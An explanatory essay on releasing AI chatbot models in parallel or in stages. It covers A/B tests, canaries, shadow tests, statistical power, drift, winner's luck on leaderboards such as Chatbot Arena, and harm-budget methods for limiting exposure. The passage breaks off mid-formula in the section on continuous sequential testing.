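# Running several AI model variants at once: what it teaches and how far it limits harm

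## Parallel and sequential release: what is being compared

Companies that run AI chatbots regularly replace the language model behind them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, and began moving ChatGPT to GPT-6 in October. A developer can switch all users to the new model, which is a sequential release. It can also use parallel deployment, serving two or more models, called variants, during the same weeks and assigning users or requests to them at random. If the current model stays in service for comparison, it is the control.

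Web companies have long compared versions of their pages in this way. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 such tests a year. It is less clear how well the practice suits AI models, and whether a developer who serves several at once learns more, learns sooner and harms fewer people.

Suppose a developer has 10 million users and three candidates to replace its current model. One candidate did best in internal tests, but the results were inconclusive. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, explains that this is normal because a new model usually improves some answers and worsens others. Only a measurement over many conversations can show whether it is better overall.

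### The developer's choices

The simplest option is to release the favourite to all 10 million. Everyone gets the new model at about the same time, nobody gets the other two candidates, and the old model goes out of service. OpenAI's October change looked much like this from outside, though the company may have run unpublished comparisons. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported that GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT's main Chat tab, starting with paid plans on 7 October and free plans the next day. Paying subscribers got a model called Sol and free users one called Luna. Two new models therefore ran at once, but which one a customer got depended on their plan, and people who pay for a chatbot probably use it differently from people who don't.

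A phased release raises the new model's traffic share (the fraction of users or requests it serves) in stages, with a check at each. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) lists LinkedIn's standard stages as 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%. With 10 million users, a 1% stage would give the new model to 100,000 people and leave 9.9 million on the old one. Engineers often call a small first stage a canary. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary for AI systems in which the new model takes perhaps 10% of live traffic, then takes over the rest if its scores hold up. If they fall, the system automatically returns to the old model.

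An A/B test can release all three candidates at once. The developer might randomly assign 5% of users, half a million people, to each candidate and leave the other 8.5 million on the control. Each person keeps the same model from visit to visit, which *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) treats as part of the design. At the end, the developer compares the group averages.

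A bandit algorithm may start from the same split, but it changes the shares as results come in. All the candidates get users early on, but any with poor results soon have few left, and most users end up with whichever has scored best. A contextual bandit picks a model for each request based on features such as the request's language or subject.

In a shadow test, the developer sends real requests to both the candidate and the current model, but shows users only the current model's answers and keeps the candidate's for study. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* recommends this step before any change that users would see. Because both models answer the same requests, differences between users don't affect the comparison, and smaller effects can be detected. A shadow test can measure the candidate's speed, cost and rate of filtered content, but it can't measure user satisfaction because users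 never see the candidate's answers.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method closely related to the shadow test that uses old conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's last reply from a past conversation, has the candidate write a new one, and counts the bad replies. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 7. The worst errors were closer to tenfold. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also may not reflect how people will write once they have the new model.

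These choices can be combined. For high-risk uses of language models in clinical software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes shadow running at first. Where a feature directly influences what users do, it proposes a limited rollout with stopping rules fixed in advance. Other designs compare models within a single person. Interleaving mixes two rankers' results into one list and credits a ranker when the user picks one of its results, and a side-by-side comparison asks the user to choose between two answers.

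### Telling a real difference from luck

The developer has to assign users to models at random, because groups formed in any other way tend to differ from the start. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more of them and also tend to stay, not because crashes make customers loyal. Random assignment spreads heavy and light users about evenly across the groups, along with every other difference between users, including those the developer never thought of.

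Suppose that 10% of users mark at least one answer as bad in an ordinary week, and the developer compares 57,600 people on one candidate with 57,600 people on the control. Even if both groups had the same model, their rates would typically differ by about 0.18 percentage points by chance, which is the standard error of the comparison.

By convention, a developer declares a difference when the gap exceeds roughly two standard errors, here about 0.35 points. If the models are equally good, the gap will exceed that threshold by chance in 5% of tests, producing a false alarm. Kohavi and Longbotham advise companies to check the false alarm rate on their own systems with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same product. With three candidates, the risk of at least one false alarm can approach 15%.

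Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If the candidate truly cuts the rate of bad marks from 10% to 9.5%, a test of this size will detect it about 80% of the time. The group size comes from a rule of thumb that Kohavi and colleagues give for 80% power and 5% false alarms:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users per group, σ² is the variance of the measurement (for a 10% rate, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting (0.005). Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples n. To detect a change of 0.1 points, from 10% to 9.9%, the developer needs 1.44 million users per group. Testing three candidates and a control would take 5.76 million users, more than half of everyone the developer serves.

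It may well need that precision. Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of A/B tests, report that effects are typically below 1% of the starting value and rarely above 2 or 3%. A change of 0.1 percentage points from a base of 10% is a 1% effect. But many of the tests they draw on changed buttons, colours or page layouts. A new language model can change every answer the product gives, so its effects could be larger.

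The formula doesn't help a developer that switches everyone at once. With 10 million users before the change and 10 million after it, the standard error is only about 0.013 points, but the two measurements come from different weeks. A school holiday or a big news story can move the rate much more than that, and adding users won't average that out. Other product changes can also affect the comparison. Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* that GPT-6 came to ChatGPT together with more visual responses. A shift in user ratings that week could therefore have come from the model or from the new format.

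Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe a test of a new default view in Microsoft Word for Android. When the old and new views ran at the same time, one engagement metric was clearly higher under the new view, by about 2.5% on average. When they plotted the old view for one week and the new view for the next, daily swings hid the difference. They estimate that a before-and-after comparison reliably detects only changes of 10% or more, while a randomised one can often detect changes below 1%. This is a rule of thumb from people who worked on Microsoft's experimentation team, and they did not test it in a head-to-head trial. But the cause they give, that usage varies over time, applies to a chatbot as much as to Word.

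### Information and safety

Whether it is better to run several models at once depends on both information and safety. The information question is how soon, and with how much certainty, the developer learns which model is better. The safety question is how many people the release harms, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

Learning and limiting harm conflict when the developer sets the traffic share. With the favourite on 1% of the 10 million users and the rest on the control, the smallest difference the developer can reliably detect is about 0.27 points. With half the users on each, it is about 0.05 points. The even split therefore exposes fifty times as many people to the favourite and makes the measurement about five times as precise. The extra precision justifies the wider exposure only if the model is sound, which is why Kohavi and Longbotham recommend an even split only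 after a period at smaller shares to check for gross errors.

Suppose the favourite has a fault that harms one user in 1,000 each week, the other two candidates are harmless, and nobody notices until the week is over.

| Choice | Users on a new model in week one | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Release the favourite to everyone | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Phased release, first stage at 1% | 100,000 | 100 |
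| A/B test, 5% for each candidate | 1,500,000 | 500 |
| Bandit | 1,500,000 at the start, if it begins from the same split | depends on whether its score reflects the harm |
| Shadow test | 0 | 0 |

The harm depends on the faulty model's share of traffic, and the number of variants has no effect of its own. Google's *Canarying Releases* makes the same point with server errors: a release that gets 5% of traffic and fails 20% of those requests raises the overall error rate by one percentage point. In the table, the three-way A/B test harms five times as many people as the cautious phased release because the favourite got 5% of users instead of 1%. If all three candidates had the fault, the test would harm 1,500 people.

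Releasing a model to a small share of users also protects less well against rare faults. If a model seriously harms one user in a million each week and the product has ten million users, a week at 1% will most likely pass without a case, but a full release will then produce about ten a week. Switching quickly back to the old model also doesn't undo harm already done, such as harm to someone who has acted on bad medical advice.

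Releasing slowly also has a downside. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, weigh the risk of a bad release against the benefit lost by holding back a good one. They propose a method that raises the share of users on the new version as fast as possible within a harm budget, which is a limit on total loss that the developer sets beforehand. For a chatbot, delay can itself cause harm. If the old model gives dangerous answers and the new one doesn't, the 99% of users still on the old model are in danger.

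A release can also serve safety while yielding little information. Axios reported that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and 9to5Mac reported that it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before other paying customers because of the model's hacking abilities. Restricting access limits who can misuse a model. But the selected organisations are not a random sample of users, so comparing them with everyone else would be weak evidence of which model is better.

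### Between the extremes

Few large software companies work at either end of this scale. Google defines a canary as a partial, temporary deployment of a change, which engineers evaluate against the rest of the service, and calls this "effectively an A/B testing process". If the developer picks the 1% at random and measures the other 99% over the same days, its phased release is a parallel deployment with two variants. Many phased releases don't meet these conditions. Xia and colleagues describe rollouts that go first to company staff, then to customers who volunteer, and then to everyone, with no control group at any stage. They propose "controlled rollout", which runs an A/B test within each of those groups.

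In a study of hundreds of controlled rollouts in Microsoft Office, 35% of the rollouts showed a statistically significant change in a guardrail metric in the two earliest groups of users. A guardrail metric is a measure, such as the crash rate, that must not get worse during a test. In 79% of those cases, the change appeared within three days. Most of the changes were between 10 and 50%, so the early groups revealed large problems. Smaller problems could be detected only in the later groups, which had hundreds of thousands of users.

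Raising a candidate model's share of users in stages can mislead the analyst. Suppose users mark 8% of answers as bad on Friday and 12% on Saturday, whichever model they have, and the candidate goes from 1% of users on Friday to 50% on Saturday. The models are equally good, but pooling the two days gives a bad-answer rate of 11.9% for the candidate and 9.3% for the control, because most of the candidate's users came on Saturday. Kohavi and Longbotham therefore want each variant's percentage fixed for the whole of an experiment. In a phased release, that means comparing the models within each stage.

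A developer can also use the early stages to fix problems in a candidate. Mao and Bojinov studied seven months of LinkedIn experiments and estimated that such staged testing brought an additional 20% improvement in one of the company's main metrics. The estimate assumes that a change has the same effect whichever week it is released, which is more plausible for an advertising tool than for a chatbot whose users are still learning what it can do.

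Mao and Bojinov also allow for several variants in the small first stage, with only the winner going on to the 50% stage. This is an obvious compromise for the developer with three candidates, but Google's engineers strongly advise running one canary at a time. Overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results, and staff struggle to keep track of the system when something goes wrong. Giving each candidate separate users removes much of the overlap, but staff still have to watch four models.

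Much of the advantage of parallel deployment over an overnight switch comes from having a control group, which a well-run phased release of a single model also has. Serving three candidates together should therefore be compared with such a release, and judged by what the second and third candidates add and how many more people they put at risk.

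## Theory: what testing several variants at once teaches

### Drift and the simultaneous control

Changes over time that distort a before-and-after comparison, which statisticians call drift, can be large for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compared conversations with the company's chatbot Claude in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use grew from 35% to 42%. School holidays explain part of this. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, coursework fell by 5 percentage points in countries where schools were in session and by 12 where students were on break. A Super Bowl advertising campaign that Anthropic ran in that period also brought in many first-time users.

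The amount of use changes too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools and classes resume* gave figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models. ChatGPT use there averaged 36.7 billion tokens (word fragments) a day in June 2025 and reached a record 78.3 billion on 18 September. The gap is wide, even though it compares a monthly average with a single day.

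Suppose users mark 5% of coursework conversations as bad, 15% of personal ones and 10% of the rest. With Anthropic's November mix, the overall rate is 10.8%. With the February mix it is 11.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Now suppose that between those months the developer released a new model, which lowers all three rates by half a percentage point. The February rate is then 11.0%. The new model does better in all three categories, but the before-and-after comparison makes it look 0.2 points worse.

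More data doesn't help. The variance of a difference between two groups of n₁ and n₀ conversations is

σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₀

With 10 million independent conversations in each period, the standard error (the square root of that variance) is 0.014 points. The developer would see a decline of 14 standard errors and feel very sure of it. A drift of D adds D² to the expected squared error, and adding users doesn't make D smaller. The 0.7-point drift is as large as the standard error of a simultaneous test with only 3,900 conversations in each group. Consecutive weeks will usually differ less than November and February, but a new school term or an advertising campaign can come between any two.

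If the developer keeps a control group in February, the control's rate is 11.5% and the new model's is 11.0%, so the measured difference is half a percentage point, which is correct. Both groups have the same holidays and new customers, so the drift cancels out.

An outside influence, such as the time of year, cancels out of the comparison only if it affects both groups equally. If the new model helps mainly with coursework, a test during the holidays will understate its benefit during term. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, note that effects often vary with the day of the week, which is one reason companies run tests for whole weeks. A control also fails if one group's model affects the other group's results, a problem known as interference.

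Medical researchers face drift in platform trials, where new treatments can join partway through and share the control group. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* warns against simply pooling all the control patients. Those who joined before a treatment entered the trial may differ from those who joined later, because of the season, a pandemic or a change in standard care. A developer who adds a fourth candidate in week three should therefore compare it with control users from week three onwards.

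### Whether parallel tests are faster

A developer that can enrol 2.88 million users a week in tests can test one candidate a week for the 0.1-point fall in bad marks discussed earlier, with 1.44 million users in each group. Three such tests in a row take three weeks. Running all three at once also takes three weeks, because each test gets only a third of the users each week. Testing one at a time, however, gives the developer a first result after one week.

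Sharing one control group reduces the number of users a test needs. With K variants of n users each and a control of m users, every comparison has variance σ²(1/n + 1/m), and the test needs Kn + m users in total. Adding people to the control improves all K comparisons at once, so the control should be larger than any variant's group. For a given variance, the total is smallest when m = √K × n. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits this rule to the statistician Dunnett. With three variants, the control should be about 1.7 times as large as each variant's group.

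| Design | Users for 3 candidates | Users for 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, each with its own control | 8.6 million | 28.8 million |
| One shared control, all groups equal | 5.8 million | 15.8 million |
| One shared control, √K times as large | 5.4 million | 12.5 million |

All three designs detect the same 0.1-point change. Most of the saving comes from sharing the control group, and the group's exact size matters less. The square-root rule assumes that the developer wants to compare each candidate with the control. *Treatment selection in multi-arm multi-stage designs* points out that a trial that must also choose between the treatments may do better with more people on the treatments.

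The saving from sharing a control matters when users are scarce. If a developer has 10 million users and limits each candidate to 1% of them, at least 97% stay on the control whether it tests one candidate or three. The control's sampling error is negligible either way, so sharing the control saves almost nothing. But if each test takes a week, testing three candidates together takes one week instead of three, because the second and third candidates get people who would otherwise have stayed on the control. This gain disappears if the 1% limit covers all new models together, because the candidates then have to split it.

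Parallel tests save the most time when an outcome is slow to appear. To find out whether a model makes people cancel their subscriptions within eight weeks, a developer has to wait eight weeks, however many users the model has. Testing three candidates takes 24 weeks one after another and eight weeks in parallel. But slow outcomes are often the hardest to measure. Azevedo and colleagues report that engineers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, consider long-run engagement more important than short-run measures, but base most decisions on the short-run measures because they can rarely detect a change in long-run engagement.

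A developer can also drop weak candidates early and give their users to the others. Suppose 1.6 million users a week test four candidates for two weeks. With equal shares, each candidate gets 800,000 users. If the developer drops the worst two after the first week, the remaining two finish with 1.2 million each. However, the developer may drop the best candidate through bad luck. After one week, a candidate whose true rate of bad marks is 0.1 points lower than a rival's will trail that rival about 7% of the time. Changing the shares also lets drift distort the comparison again unless the developer compares models within each period, as *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* warns for medical trials. Bandit algorithms continually shift users toward the candidates that are doing better, and interleaving reduces the number of people needed by comparing rankers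 within one user.

### Many ideas tested briefly or a few tested well

So far the number of candidates has been fixed. A developer with a limited number of test users could also try more candidates and test each less thoroughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) studies this choice. In its model, a company has a list of ideas of unknown quality and a fixed number of users. The company decides how many users to assign to each idea, then adopts every idea it expects to help.

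The best plan depends on how common very large effects are. Suppose the number of ideas with an effect larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. Effects twice as large are then a quarter as common if α is 2, and one thirty-second as common if α is 5. A low α means a fat tail, in which a few ideas account for much of the total gain.

A company that adopts only ideas with clearly positive results will find those whose true effect is several times σ/√n. Adding up the value of these ideas gives a rough formula for what a small test of n users is worth:

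value ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

With α = 2, the value grows with the square root of n. If one test is split into four tests of different ideas, each with a quarter of the users, each is worth half as much as the original test, so the total value doubles. With α = 5, the value grows with n², and the same split reduces the total to a quarter of the original. At α = 3, splitting doesn't change the total.

Azevedo and colleagues used about 1,505 experiments at Bing to estimate that α is between 1 and 2, which means the tail is very fat. Bing's typical test ran for a week on about 20 million users. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that these tests were larger than necessary and that Bing would gain by testing more ideas. It could test 20% more ideas if it stopped screening them out beforehand.

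A chatbot developer should be careful with this result. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their estimate to smaller and newer products. Bing could also adopt every good idea, because one improvement to the results page rarely rules out another, whereas a developer choosing a main model can keep only one. The theory also leaves out effects on users during the test, because it treats these effects as small compared with those after adoption. That may be reasonable for a search page, but extreme effects can also be negative, and testing many hastily prepared models is likely to expose users to some of them.

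Running many small tests can make sense even when large gains are rare. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests at Netflix using thin-tailed normal distributions. It found that if tests cost nothing, the company should run many more of them with fewer users in each, but noted that real costs complicate this advice. Training another language model usually costs far more than designing another web page, so cost may well determine whether an AI developer should follow it.

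Tests can also be too small to be useful. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the effects of ideas are normally distributed, the first few users in a test add almost no value, because no result from them would change the decision. In its example, a company has 1,000 business units and an idea that it expects, but isn't sure, will be harmful. The usual power calculation calls for a test on 890 units. If testing on all 1,000 would cost 1% of revenue, the most profitable test uses only 110. These numbers are illustrative, and with others the usual calculation could give a test that is too small.

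### Revising between stages

A developer who tests every candidate at once can't use what it learns from one to improve the next. In a LinkedIn case that Mao and Bojinov describe, a team tested a new automatic bidding method for advertisers in stages. The first stage showed gains overall, but campaigns with small audiences were spending less of their budgets. The team traced the problem to a single setting that governed all campaigns, made it adapt to each one, and confirmed in later stages that the fix worked.

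Mao and Bojinov measure the value of a revision by subtracting the original version's lead over the control in the earlier stage from the revised version's lead in the later one. Suppose the first version of a chatbot model has a bad-mark rate of 10.6% when the control's is 10.8%, and the revised version has a rate of 11.0% when the control's is 11.5%. The lead grew from 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, so the revision was worth 0.3 points, even though the model's own rate got worse. Without a control in both stages, the developer would probably have concluded that the revision did harm.

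Mao and Bojinov applied this to 1,065 LinkedIn experiments. The 20% improvement they report means that the value of revisions equaled 20.3% of the year-on-year rise in a measure of user engagement, not that the measure itself rose by a fifth. The result also misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Its p-value is 0.068, so if revisions had no value, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. However, the total includes only features that reached half of LinkedIn's users, so it leaves out any harm the company avoided by abandoning a feature early.

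The gains were larger for features that started with 1% of users, which teams generally considered risky or unfinished, and close to zero for those that started at 25%. A new language model is probably more like the risky features. If its developer can fix faults within days, for example by changing the model's standing instructions, testing candidates one at a time has an advantage over testing them in parallel, because the results from one can be used to improve the next. If each revision takes months of training, testing one at a time takes much longer.

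### The winner's luck

With more candidates, the developer is also more likely to pick one that was merely lucky. Suppose K variants are equally good and each score has the same standard error. The chance that a given score is less than z standard errors above the truth is Φ(z), the cumulative normal probability, so the chance that all K scores are below that point is Φ(z)^K. Setting this to one half gives the median error in the highest score. For 10 variants, Φ(z) has to be 0.933, so the median error is 1.50 standard errors. For 27 variants, Φ(z) has to be 0.975, so it is 1.95. The average errors are slightly higher, at 1.54 and 2.00.

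With 57,600 users per variant and a 10% rate of bad marks, one standard error is 0.125 points. The best of ten identical models will look about 0.19 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 0.25. If the total number of users is fixed, this overestimate grows faster as variants are added, because each variant gets fewer users. Going from three variants to 27 then triples the standard error and makes the overestimate about seven times as large.

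This matters most when the developer compares the winner with the control. If ten variants are exactly as good as the control, and the control group is very large, there is a 22% chance that at least one variant will appear significantly better by the usual standard. With 27 variants, the chance is about 50%. A developer who tests candidates one after another and keeps the best has the same problem, because choosing the highest score causes it.

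Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, provides a real case. People enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and on the usual scale a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there and could publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a competitor whose models are also in the ranking.

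They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In simulations, they estimated how much a company gains by submitting many variants. The paper's summary box gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants.

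Arena, the company that runs the ranking, replied that the effect is much smaller. Its simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and it said even this fades as new votes arrive. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note on the simulation, Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had confused choosing a lucky model with choosing a better one. It argued that helping a company find its best model is part of what a ranking is for.

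Arena is closer to the truth about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models should then score about 14 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is also ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But noise of that size was enough to move a model past four competitors, and a company allowed to publish only its best score can exploit it. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes instead of the 50% an equal model would win, a difference that users would hardly notice but that can decide which model ranks first.

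In most real tests the winner is partly better and partly lucky. If the variants' true quality varies about as much as the measurement error, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant will be real. A developer can correct for this by reducing its estimate of the lead. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use many past experiments to improve the estimate from each one. This method suits a company like Bing, which has run many experiments, better than a developer that has released five models.

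Testing the winner again is simpler. The developer uses the first test only to choose the winner, then estimates the improvement from a second test against the control. The second test should use different people, since some of the first group may be generous raters. For three candidates with a shared control, a full second test raises the total from 5.4 million users to about 8.3 million.

Arena, then called LMArena, adopted a version of this remedy. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) made scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release if more than 10 models had been privately tested in parallel. Its more recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants but marks any score from private testing as preliminary until there are enough new votes. How well this works depends on whether the old votes still count. If a ranking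 adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, about three fifths of the original excess remains, whereas a score from new votes alone has none of it.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct a poor choice of measure. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. A model like that could keep its high score in every retest and still be worse at the work people need done.

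Retesting a candidate takes users who could have tried another one, but it may be worthwhile. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (2026) simulated product teams that could run five tests in each round. On the hardest set of problems, teams that used some of their tests to recheck the leading prototypes reached 93% of the best possible result, compared with 85% for teams that used all five on new prototypes.

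## Theory: how a test can be kept within a limit on harm

Developers can decide how much harm is acceptable and then calculate how many people can be given a new model. Often they set the model's share of traffic by habit, such as 1% of users one week and 5% the next.

### Tolerable risk at LinkedIn

LinkedIn made an early attempt to keep tests within a limit on harm. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and that in 2015 its teams used more than 300 different sequences of traffic shares. An average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. Teams waited about as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%, although the early stages are meant to catch bad faults and the later ones to measure precisely.

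SQR stands for speed, quality and risk. Its rule for raising the traffic share rests on a simple product:

risk = |effect| × trigger rate × traffic share

The effect is the relative change in some metric, and the trigger rate is the fraction of traffic that the feature touches. The owner of each metric sets a ceiling on risk based on how much damage to that metric the company would accept in a day. Suppose a new chatbot model touches every conversation and makes a metric 4% worse. Its risk is 0.4% at a 10% share and 1% at a 25% share, so a ceiling of 0.5% would allow the 10% share but not the 25% share. Xu and colleagues also set minimum values for the trigger rate and share used in the calculation, so that a terrible change counts as risky even if few people see it.

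The true effect isn't known in advance, so LinkedIn's software estimates it again each day. It then recommends the largest share whose risk looks tolerable, a halt if every share looks too risky, or another day of waiting. Xu and colleagues accepted up to a 20% chance of calling a risky increase safe, but only a 1% chance of blocking a safe one, because LinkedIn had other ways to spot bad experiments quickly. If seven days pass without a clear result, the software recommends raising the share anyway, which is a sensible default for a new button but a poor one when the harm is too rare to show up in a week.

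Xu and colleagues replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. It expanded 71% of them to half of all users in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken, and flagged the other 29% as too risky. For 58% of the experiments, it recommended a larger share after one day at 5% of users, and a full week of data supported every one of those recommendations. The replay shows that the rule is consistent but not that it is right, since nobody knows which of the 484 features were truly harmful.

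SQR also judges each stage separately, so a series of tolerable stages can add up to a loss that nobody agreed to.

### One budget for the whole release

Li and colleagues fixed this by giving the whole release a single harm budget. They define the cost of a release as its summed effect on the people who get the new version. For each of those people, it is the difference between their outcome with the new version and the outcome they would have had with the old one. If we count losses as positive numbers, the requirement is

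P(total cost stays within B) ≥ 1 − δ

B is the budget for harm, and δ is the tolerance, the chance of exceeding that budget that the developer accepts. The developer sets both before the release starts. It can't observe the harm directly because each person gets only one version at a time, so it uses the control group to estimate what would have happened to people on the new version if they had kept the old one.

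Each stage t gets its own tolerance Δₜ, and the stages together have to satisfy

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

The left side is the chance of getting through all T stages without overspending if each stage uses its full tolerance. With ten equal stages and a total tolerance of 5%, each stage gets about 0.51%. Li and colleagues suggest keeping part of the budget for later stages when a team expects to improve the feature along the way. Before each stage, their algorithm picks the largest group, up to half of the users, that keeps the chance of overspending within that stage's tolerance. If even a tiny group is too risky, nobody gets the new version in that stage.

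Suppose a developer measures how many minutes a user loses to wrong answers in a week. It sets a budget of 500 minutes and a tolerance of 1% for the first stage. It has no reason to think the new model better or worse than the old one, but it is unsure, and it describes its uncertainty about the average effect as a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute per user. Differences between individuals add a variance of 20. The cost for m users then has a standard deviation of √(m² + 20m), and the 1% point of a bell curve lies 2.33 standard deviations from the middle. The limit is therefore the largest m for which

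2.33 × √(m² + 20m) ≤ 500

That gives 205 users. If the developer expects each user to lose a minute with the new model, it has to add m to the left side, and the limit falls to 143.

Almost all the risk comes from the m² term. At 205 users, uncertainty about the model's average effect contributes about 42,000 to the variance, and individual differences contribute 4,100. Individual differences tend to average out as the group grows, but an error about the average effect is multiplied by the number of users. Better testing before release therefore allows a larger first stage. If internal tests halve the developer's uncertainty to half a minute, it can give the model to 391 people on the same budget. To start with 1% of 10 million users at the original uncertainty, it needs a budget of about 233,000 minutes, or 2.3 minutes for each person in the test.

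The group can grow quickly once results come in. Suppose each version accounts for half of that variance of 20, and the control group is large. If the first 205 users do as well as the control, the developer can give the model to about 780 more people at the same 1% tolerance. If the first users lose a minute each, they have used about 205 minutes of the budget, and the next stage can include only about 130 people.

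All this relies on the bell curve. Li and colleagues also give a version that needs only the mean and variance of the harm, whatever the shape of its distribution. It replaces the 2.33 in the example with 9.95, which cuts the first stage from 205 people to 41. A developer shouldn't trust the bell curve for rare severe harm, but avoiding that assumption makes the release much slower.

### How well the budget held

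To test the method, Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases in each of five settings. Every release had ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%. In four of the settings the new version's average effect stayed constant, and between 1.2% and 1.5% of releases went over budget. That held when outcomes were yes or no instead of following a bell curve, and when extreme outcomes were more common. (The paper lists the effect as positive in two of these settings, but a helpful version could hardly have overspent, so the sign is probably a slip.)

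In the fifth setting, the new version started out harmless and became one unit worse with each stage. About 18% of releases went over budget, more than three times the tolerance. The algorithm predicts the next stage from the average of the earlier ones, so it always underestimates the harm when a version keeps getting worse. A chatbot could easily behave like this, because people may start to trust a new model with more serious questions after a few weeks, and attackers who look for the weakest variant need time to find it.

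Li and colleagues also compared their method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. They had only group averages, so they simulated individual users and shrank the population ten-thousandfold. The schedule LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement looked roughly like the one the algorithm produces with a budget of 1,500, a tolerance of 1% and a limit of 400 on the early stages. Li and colleagues conclude that one can work out afterwards what risk a company was implicitly willing to take.

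This is weak evidence that the method protects anyone. They chose the budget to resemble an existing schedule, and in all six stages the new version was either as good as the old one or at most 0.3% better, so there was no harm to limit. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the method on a real release that went wrong, or on a language model. In their simulations, the method kept to the budget, while Thompson sampling, a bandit method with no budget built in, exceeded it.

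### Several variants on one budget

Li and colleagues consider one new version at a time, but their arithmetic extends to several. Suppose the developer in the example has three candidates and is as uncertain about each as before. If the candidates' faults are unrelated, a bad result for one will often coincide with a decent result for another. With m users for each candidate, the variances add up to 3(m² + 20m). The budget of 500 minutes then allows 114 users for each candidate, or 342 in all, compared with 205 for one candidate alone.

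Spreading the test over three models lets the developer expose two thirds more people at the same risk of exceeding the limit on harm. But this holds only if the models fail independently. If all three share the same faults, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same data, they count as one model, and the developer can expose only 205 people in total, or 68 per model.

The calculation also limits only the total loss. Each candidate now has 114 users instead of 205, so the developer learns less about each one. If the developer gives each candidate its own budget of 500 minutes, it accepts a possible total loss of 1,500 minutes.

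### Checking continuously

A developer that makes decisions only at the end of each stage leaves a faulty model running until then. It would do better to check continuously and withdraw the model as soon as the evidence is clear, but ordinary significance tests aren't suited to this. Their 5% false alarm rate applies to a single look at the data, and each further look adds another chance of a false alarm.

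Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), who work at Netflix, had seen developers there run the same test repeatedly to try to catch faults early. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, they measured how often this causes false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 observations per version. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons, while a test designed for continuous checking gave none.

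Tests of this kind, which statisticians call anytime-valid, work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The developer starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the data fit a change better than no change and shrinks when they don't. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair and the stake stays at 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The developer can therefore check the stake after every conversation and stop when it reaches 20, and the false alarm rate will still be at most 5%.

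Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, work this out for counts of bad events, such as crash reports and calls to customer support. The simplest case is one where the control group is so large that its rate is practically known. With a standard setting of their formula, the stake is then

M = n! × e^L / (1 + L)^(n+1)

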